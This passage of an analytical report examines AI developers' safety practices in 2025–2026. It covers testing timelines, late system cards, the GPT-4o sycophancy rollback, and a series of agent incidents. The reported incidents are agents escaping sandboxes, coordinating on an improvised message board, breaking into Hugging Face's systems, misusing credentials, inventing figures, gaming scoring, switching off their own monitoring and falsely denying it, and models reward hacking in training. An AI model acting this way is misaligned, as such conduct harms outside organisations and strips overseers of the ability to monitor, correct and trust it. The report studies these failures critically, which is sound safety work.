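Outside testers have gained better access since then. OpenAI says it has given them early checkpoints and models with fewer safeguards. In some cases, it says, it has also given them the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before answering. In September 2026, METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

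The evidence on how much time testers get is less encouraging. METR wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, and that more effort would probably have produced better performance. In early 2026 a US government centre had one week to look for biological dangers in Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A fuller review takes much longer. METR took more than seven weeks, from March 6 to April 27, to review Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed little risk from automated research, according to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had released the model in February, and by February 24 its staff were already using an early version of a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview.

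During that review Anthropic could also veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Its October agreement with METR removed the power to block conclusions.

### What former employees have said

Three people who left OpenAI in 2024 publicly criticised its priorities. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on controlling future AI systems, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. William Saunders, a safety researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had pioneered some safety tests but repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour.

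There is good reason to think they were sincere. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. But the three came from the part of the company whose requests had lost out, and they shared colleagues and concerns, so their accounts are not independent. Leike also joined Anthropic, a competitor. Their testimony supports the claim that production pressure was strong at OpenAI up to early 2024, but it does not establish which tests OpenAI shortened or how the company works now.

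Specific allegations are more useful because other people can check them. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had. This establishes that Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, skipped a required review.

In April 2025, another former OpenAI employee, who remained anonymous, described something closer to structural secrecy. The employee said knowledge of safety procedures was so scattered that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was responsible.

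### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 three developers released major models without the usual safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that the March release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. In between, one of its safety advisers said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not shared the results.

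OpenAI's explanation is the easiest to defend, since OpenAI already had more capable models. Google's is weaker because the public could use the model even though Google called it experimental. Without a card, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer ran the tests, and a card that arrives weeks later is too late to help early users decide whether to use the model.

Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. Developers can still dispute what counts as new. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from Google. On February 12, 2026, Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance.

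A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project, the advocacy group behind Gallagher's article, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this unannounced model all along, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Google may well have done the tests it described, but it had not published them when people began using the update.

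Disclosure does not guarantee compliance either. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the rule did not apply to coding models. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding tools, which act more independently. She could check the release against xAI's rule because the score was public.

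### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

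OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up and penalized it for answers they gave a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

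Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these comments but launched it because of the positive signals from users. Two days after completing the rollout, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

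The favourable results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to score well on. The trial was unlikely to reveal that the model was getting good ratings through flattery. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

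Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated tests and user trials override the human testers' concerns. This is clearly right in hindsight, but the testers' warning was vague. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The newsletter Interconnects points out that models often seem odd during development, and that relying on impressions feels risky when hundreds of other signals look fine. Judging whether OpenAI should always stop when its testers are uneasy would also require knowing how often they were uneasy about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI did not publish.

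OpenAI went ahead with its launch despite a doubt that nobody could quantify, as NASA did after the Challenger teleconference. Unlike NASA, OpenAI could undo its mistake within days.

OpenAI published its analysis a week after the rollout and promised to formally treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. The system card for GPT-5, published that August, included measurements of sycophancy. The promise to act on testers' impressions is harder to verify, because the public does not usually hear about launches a company decides against.

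### When models pass the tests meant to rule out danger

Many tests for dangerous abilities use an easier version of the dangerous task. It is reassuring when a model fails such a test, but passing is only weak evidence that the model can do the real task, as Anthropic found in biology. Once a model passes, the developer can build a harder test, rely on human judgment, or apply stronger safeguards as a precaution.

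In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research ability. In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster with the help of experimental software, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Because the tests were no longer informative, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's job.

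The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

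METR found serious flaws in this evidence:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have looked completely reassuring.
- Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk. A follow-up of this kind can correct mistakes in one direction only, and people may feel pressure to change their answers.
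- One of the five never directly answered the question about the threshold, so "none of the 16" was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.
- A model could greatly speed up AI research while people still choose its direction, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a risky field of research. This record is informative because many users would have tried to automate research, and success would have been hard to miss. But Anthropic did not have this record when it released the model.

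### Honest uncertainty or a lower standard

When a test is no longer informative, a developer may replace it with judgment. This is honest if the developer admits that it now knows less and takes more care as a result. If it reaches the same verdict on weaker evidence and changes nothing else, its standard has fallen. Anthropic's system cards contain examples of both.

In February, Anthropic responded well in one important respect. It called its case for Opus 4.6 "more tenuous" than for any previous model and prepared a sabotage risk report that would meet the requirements for a model above the threshold. It had promised this with the previous model, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult, subjective judgment. However, it planned to publish the report only after the launch.

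In the same system card, Anthropic also reported a more worrying change to how it judges the virology trial. It had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important sign of danger. After consulting experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to be much more helpful to meet it. Anthropic argued that the new threshold better reflects the difficulty of turning a written protocol into laboratory work. That may be correct, and Opus 4.6 would not have met either threshold. But Anthropic made the change after Opus 4.5 had come within about one failure of the old threshold, and that timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the new one is better or just more convenient.

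By April the research tests could no longer help Anthropic show that a model was below the threshold. In a new survey, one of 18 staff thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. In February, the numbers had fallen after Anthropic talked to the respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen with the new survey, but did not talk to the respondents this time. This is a small example of the cycle Vaughan described, because the explanation for the awkward answers in February became a reason not to investigate the new ones.

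The survey mattered less by then. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had replaced the entry-level threshold, and the company now relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had watched how staff used the model. To make this judgment easier to assess, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Such examples are good evidence that the model could not replace a researcher, but they do little to show that it could not greatly speed up the work of researchers who supervise it. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

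Anthropic also became less confident in its judgments about biological weapons. In June it found that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than before. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic expanded its biological safeguards, so it did more than repeat its old conclusion on weaker evidence.

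Anthropic has sometimes used an earlier model as its baseline. In July it judged the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 to be very low, partly because the model was no more capable than Claude Fable 5, which had the same rating. The inference is sound if the earlier rating was right, but any mistake in that rating carries over to the new model. By September, after incidents over the summer, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

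OpenAI responded less cautiously to a missing test in February 2026. It classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as "High" in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. On this reading, the missing test counted in favour of doing less, although a developer that cannot measure a dangerous ability has reason to apply the safeguard until it can.

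Disagreement over Anthropic's judgments has continued. On November 9 it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz accepts most of Anthropic's risk assessments but says its decisions ultimately rest on "vibes", though he thinks this usually gives good results. He rejects the finding that the model is below the threshold for automated research, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability, and it is uncertain enough that the new model could be on either side of the threshold. He also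 wants Anthropic to specify which biology test results would put a model over the higher threshold, because each new model scores only moderately above the last.

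## Unexplained model behaviour and the incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. An agent that reads a web page or email containing instructions may follow them instead of its user's, so an attacker can hijack the agent by planting text where the agent will read it. Security researchers call this well-known flaw prompt injection.

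In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the industry had grown used to such flaws, which he described using Vaughan's term. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his main claims. Rehberger says companies treat model output as reliable and safe, although it is unpredictable and an attacker may have shaped it. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they lower their guard or stop having people check what agents do, reasoning that "it worked last time". He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

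Rehberger is right that the record is weak evidence, because attackers choose when to strike and an agent becomes a better target as companies give it more access. His claim that companies have become less careful over time is harder to check, because that requires figures on how often people reviewed agents' actions before and how often they do now.

In the incidents that made headlines in 2026, agents broke rules while working on tasks their own developers had given them, without anyone having planted instructions.

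### Warnings at OpenAI before July

One early case involved the model for long tasks whose internal use OpenAI paused. According to OpenAI, staff had told the model to post a result only to the company's chat system, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on a public website. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to confine it, and then posted the result publicly. Other people had copied the method before OpenAI took the post down. Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

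OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying some of the model's past work, and rated every unwanted action that the monitoring missed as low severity. In one case, the model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command happened to time out. In another, it tried for no good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. The ratings may be right, since the possible damage was limited. But if reviewers rate such actions by their consequences, they will keep rating them low as long as the attempts fail.

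OpenAI published this account on July 20. It reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the model several weeks earlier. The same day, it found evidence that its agents had attacked another company.

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traces that attack to the spring. On May 8, an agent in training received a task that depended on files from the internet, but it had no permission to go online. It tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By May 26, some agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden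 internet access.

On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and warned the manufacturer. It resumed hacking tests on July 7. By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a previously unknown weakness and had set up a new message board.

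OpenAI's staff noticed agents misusing the same service three times before the attack. OpenAI has not said how the team that noticed it in May classified it. In June the responders treated it as part of a test, which was an easy mistake because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. In July OpenAI treated it as a software flaw and fixed the flaw, which was necessary but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for a way out and share what they found. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded only after the attack that this was a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as of security.

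OpenAI also acknowledges that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". One team had seen the board in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June, so the information existed inside the company, which makes this a case of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

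### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, agents from OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers, and downloaded private material. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

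OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents, but that alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its connection to the Hugging Face break-in when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found, and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the break-in.

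OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to tasks that may be impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board. Another cause, according to OpenAI, was that agents sent messages that led other agents away from their tasks. This resembles prompt injection without an attacker, so the flaw that worried Rehberger may have played a part after all.

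The two investigations differ about the purpose of the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to find the solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce passing answers for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained improperly, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR understands that OpenAI's test did not check for this. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed impossible tasks. OpenAI might then have overestimated their ability and had less reason to look for a problem.

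Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI later found in its records that some agents had been rewarded for completing tasks by means they were not supposed to use. During at least one training run behind the main model, this kind of probing and serious unauthorized communication both became more common. The models' written reasoning contained the evidence, but OpenAI had mainly monitored such reasoning in internal coding work, not in training and tests. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it introduced afterwards would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

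The agents were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. Removing safeguards is a sensible way to measure a model's full capabilities, but containment then depends entirely on the sandbox. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models compromised systems outside their task over 100 times less often when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The danger was therefore lower for customers than inside the company, where developers test their strongest models.

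### What OpenAI reported afterwards

From mid-May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI knew about the edits for weeks but disclosed them only after Reuters reported them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Willison (2026) guesses that the same or similar agents were editing a Wikipedia test page from May 12, so the public could probably have seen traces of the behaviour two months before the attack.

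NASA's reviewers also treated resemblance to an earlier anomaly as a reason for less concern, although a second, similar incident is evidence that the problem recurs. OpenAI, however, was explaining why it had not published the case, not why it had tolerated it, and no company can announce every odd thing its models do. Its statement also said that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" to write up in system cards, but had followed the ordinary procedure for a security breach in the Hugging Face case. Similar behaviour by agents could therefore receive an urgent response or none, depending on whether it had damaged someone's security.

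The table compares how quickly OpenAI recognized and reported the main cases.

| Incident | Happened | OpenAI identified it | OpenAI told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before Reuters' report | After Reuters' report |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | September 10 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 (Hugging Face), July 21 (public) |
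| Agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | September 20 | September 20 | Late September |
| Agents weaken their own monitoring | Early October | October 6 (second case) | October 20 |

The Medicare case began with an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines. It gained unauthorized access to the portal and opened some private files, though Australian officials said it had not reached anyone's personal data. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to tell the Australian government, although it had told Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection.

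OpenAI's search of its records found many more cases. Agents had tried to bypass protections on US government websites, including the Census Bureau's, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*. The government data they took was public, but agents also sent ChatGPT users' images to outside sites at least 53 times. OpenAI classifies some of this conduct as "agent spam". By early October it had notified more than 100 organizations and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*.

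In September OpenAI also began to publish cases of misalignment soon after finding them, even before fixing the cause. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the first six, several of which OpenAI had discovered on May 25. In one of those, a model that was asked about earnings in a California county found someone's access key, used it without permission, and invented the figures when it could not retrieve them. OpenAI therefore knew of a similar, smaller case nearly seven weeks before agents used other people's credentials against Hugging Face.

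The case of September 20 is more troubling in one respect, because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring. An agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. In August it had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert was false. If that rule applied to this alert, OpenAI missed the deadline by a wide margin.

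OpenAI then found earlier cases of the same kind that its monitoring had rated as less serious than it should have. It had misread some alerts by assuming that an agent had not got out if it had not obtained the information it was looking for, although the agent's requests had reached outside services. An agent can escape and still find nothing useful, so failure at its task does not show that it was contained. OpenAI added new network controls, paused much of its work with its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

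### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed on October 20. On October 3, an agent repairing software turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It was applying an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. In the other case, discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its connection to the monitor so that the code would match a model version, then told the user that it had not done so. Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring and had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it.

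OpenAI suggested that this might be a harmless kind of excessive persistence, but admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation". Ghaffary's *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

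Denar's *AI агентите ја презедоа контролата* reports that OpenAI did not put either case in its highest severity class. The consequences support that decision, since nobody reported any damage, both cases happened inside the company, and in the first one the monitor kept running and saving its reports. But their severity also depends on why they happened. If the agents were reading instructions too literally, clearer instructions and a monitor that agents cannot switch off would largely solve the problem. If the agents tend to avoid oversight, the cases are much more serious, because future misbehaviour would be harder to detect. The false denial fits the second explanation slightly better, though models also make false claims about routine work. A rating based on consequences is provisional until OpenAI knows which explanation is right.

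Feynman's objection to the O-ring decisions applies here too, although OpenAI at least says openly that it has no explanation, and it is building tests for the tendency. OpenAI would begin to accept the behaviour as normal if cases continued without an explanation and it kept assigning the same rating because the previous ones had turned out all right.

### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced its cases, the earliest from April, to misconfigured tests. In a misconfigured test, the people running it have left open a connection they believed was closed. Such a breach is therefore weaker evidence about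 a model's tendency to break out than OpenAI's case, where agents had to overcome barriers, but it shows more about how carefully people set up the test.

Anthropic's cases began in April, but it did not disclose them until July 30, two weeks after Hugging Face announced the break-in. If Anthropic's staff saw the breaches as they happened and carried on, that would suggest normalization. If they found them only by going back through old records, that would be a serious failure of monitoring rather than normalization, because staff cannot come to accept an anomaly they have not noticed.

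The timing across companies is also inconclusive. Three developers had similar failures within a few months, which would be expected if models everywhere had just become good enough at hacking to escape ordinary test environments, or if all three developers had copied the same testing habits from one another.

### Drift, a normal accident or a first encounter

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988. A Cornell graduate student released a program to measure the size of the early internet, but a bug made it disable about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. A Cornell commission blamed his "reckless disregard" for the consequences, but also noted that computer scientists had no clear rules about security or about reporting problems. The worm led to a national emergency response team, which started with four part-time workers,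 and building anything like an international network took another 15 years. The essay's author, who is writing a history of hacking, thinks people should expect such accidents and even welcome them, because they warn of deliberate attacks to come.

Several facts fit Perrow's theory of normal accidents. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents combined. The shared service existed partly to reduce agents' direct contact with the internet, but the agents used it to get online, which fits Perrow's warning that safety devices can create new dangers. This complexity helps to explain why the agents found a way out, but not why the tests were running. Perrow's theory also requires tight coupling, which leaves operators little time to intervene, whereas OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the June alert and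 the breach and could have stopped the tests on any of those days.

Drift explains that better. Staff saw agents misuse the same service repeatedly, let the test continue in June, and resumed testing two days after discovering the compromise in July. But the central part of Vaughan's cycle, a formal acceptance that becomes a precedent, is missing. OpenAI has published nothing to show that the June responders knew what the other team had seen in May. If they did not, the anomaly seemed new to each group, and the company failed to pass on information rather than gradually lowering a standard. The sequence also took about two months, compared with four years of O-ring damage. The decision about the German wiki comes closer to normalization, because OpenAI compared a new case with known ones and treated the resemblance as a reason to do less.

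The most favourable reading, that OpenAI met a new ability for the first time and disclosed it promptly, is only partly right. The ability was new in that earlier models had given up at barriers, and OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. OpenAI also acted quickly once it knew. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the main model, and it gave METR's investigators about 1,300 transcripts. NASA did nothing comparable when it first found an eroded O-ring. But by July OpenAI had seen the behaviour before, and its fastest disclosure concerned a break-in that the victim had already announced.

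The long list of incidents since August does not by itself count against this reading. Many of them happened before the attack, and OpenAI found them because it had started looking. The September and October cases are better evidence about its current practice. OpenAI reported them within weeks, and its monitoring caught the September escape, but staff were slow to stop the run.

On the public evidence, structural secrecy and poor classification explain the weeks before the attack better than full normalization does. That judgment depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and studied the agents' conduct almost entirely between July 7 and 13. Their scope did not include OpenAI's investigation process or the earlier incidents in training. METR also says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced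 some of its drafting choices, though it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI's internal records could settle several of the open questions:

- Did the team that saw the message board in May report it, and to whom? If no report left the team, later responders had nothing to normalize.
- Why did the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27? A reference to earlier harmless cases would point to normalization, while concern about a deadline would point to production pressure.
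- How many alerts like the one in June had turned out to be harmless? If there had been hundreds, letting the test run was an understandable error. If there had been two or three, it is much harder to defend.
- Before testing resumed on July 7, did someone have to show that the environment was safe, or did it restart because nobody had shown that it was dangerous?
- What severity ratings did similar behaviour receive from one month to the next? Ratings that fell while the behaviour stayed the same would be the clearest sign of drift.
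- What exactly had OpenAI told the agents to do? Forlini notes that the company left these instructions out of its report, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly it had set the limits that the agents crossed.

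## Cases in which developers tightened their standards

AI developers have also tightened their standards, sometimes before their models had caused any known harm. These early changes are the hardest for drift theory to explain, because an organization that is reassured by the absence of known harm has little reason to add safeguards.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

Anthropic began preparing its ASL-3 safeguards while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company expected models in the near future to come closer to the threshold. Anthropic switched the safeguards on in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and said in its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, that it had not determined whether the model required them. The safeguards have stayed in force for customers, although Anthropic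 later found that it had left filters off for contractors for almost a year.

The provisional wording may also have been convenient for Anthropic. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accepted that the company had changed an earlier commitment, but asked whether it had technically avoided breaking that commitment by treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without declaring it one.

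OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools on its own. OpenAI rated the model "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. It gave GPT-5 the same rating in August. Both companies announced the stricter safeguards on the day they released the model. The visible downsides were extra work and some blocked requests from honest users, so neither case shows that a company would give up a launch.

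### Was the caution about biology excessive?

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 beginners. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group.

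These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A standard calculation from such small numbers gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates, so the models could have almost tripled a beginner's chances or cut them by more than three-quarters. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are evidence against a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

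If the models really gave no help, the risk that the 2025 safeguards addressed was smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI feared. That would not make the decisions wrong, since neither company had the results at the time and both could relax the safeguards later. But it would be a reason to trust written biology tests less, because models can do well on them without helping a beginner much in a laboratory.

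The trial is weaker evidence about later models. If beginners failed because they lacked manual skill, improved written instructions may not help them much, but a newer model might be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a description or a photograph. The trial also tested beginners, whereas by June 2026 Anthropic was worried about well-resourced attackers. A repeat with current models would be more informative if it were larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, researchers would need about 640 participants, roughly four times as many as in the original trial. If a trial of that size found no effect, a developer could relax its biology safeguards for those models without drifting.

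### Restricted releases over hacking ability

Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* reports that the score of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and that OpenAI warned that coming models might reach its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI rated High in that category. OpenAI had projected a measured trend and acted on it without waiting for an attack, as calibrated learning requires. For the same release, however, it read its framework narrowly and did not apply the safeguards against misalignment.

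In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. By the summer, Anthropic was offering customers Claude Fable 5, a strong new model with cyber safeguards, and selected partners Claude Mythos 5, which does not have them. Whether this loosened the April restriction depends on how well the safeguards work, and a developer that has built better ones has a legitimate reason to sell more widely.

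OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a written rule constraining a developer. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's framework then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing work on a model over hacking risks.

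Later tests confirmed the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. On September 1, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

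One of those safeguards was training Astra to refuse prohibited requests. It refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past this layer fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five. If a successful request to Astra could do more than five times as much damage as one to Sol, the expected harm at this layer would still have risen, though OpenAI has further filters behind it. A developer can tighten every safeguard and still end up closer to Rasmussen's safety boundary if its models' capabilities grow faster than its safeguards improve.

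### Repairs to Anthropic's training before the July incidents

Anthropic also tightened its training methods in the spring of 2026, before the public knew of any AI agent attacking a company. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks in training environments, and the model can learn to cheat if an environment has a flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February staff saw Mythos Preview writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many caveats to earn a reward for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version.

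By then Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. That month it also began a company-wide security effort, which took product engineers away from most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

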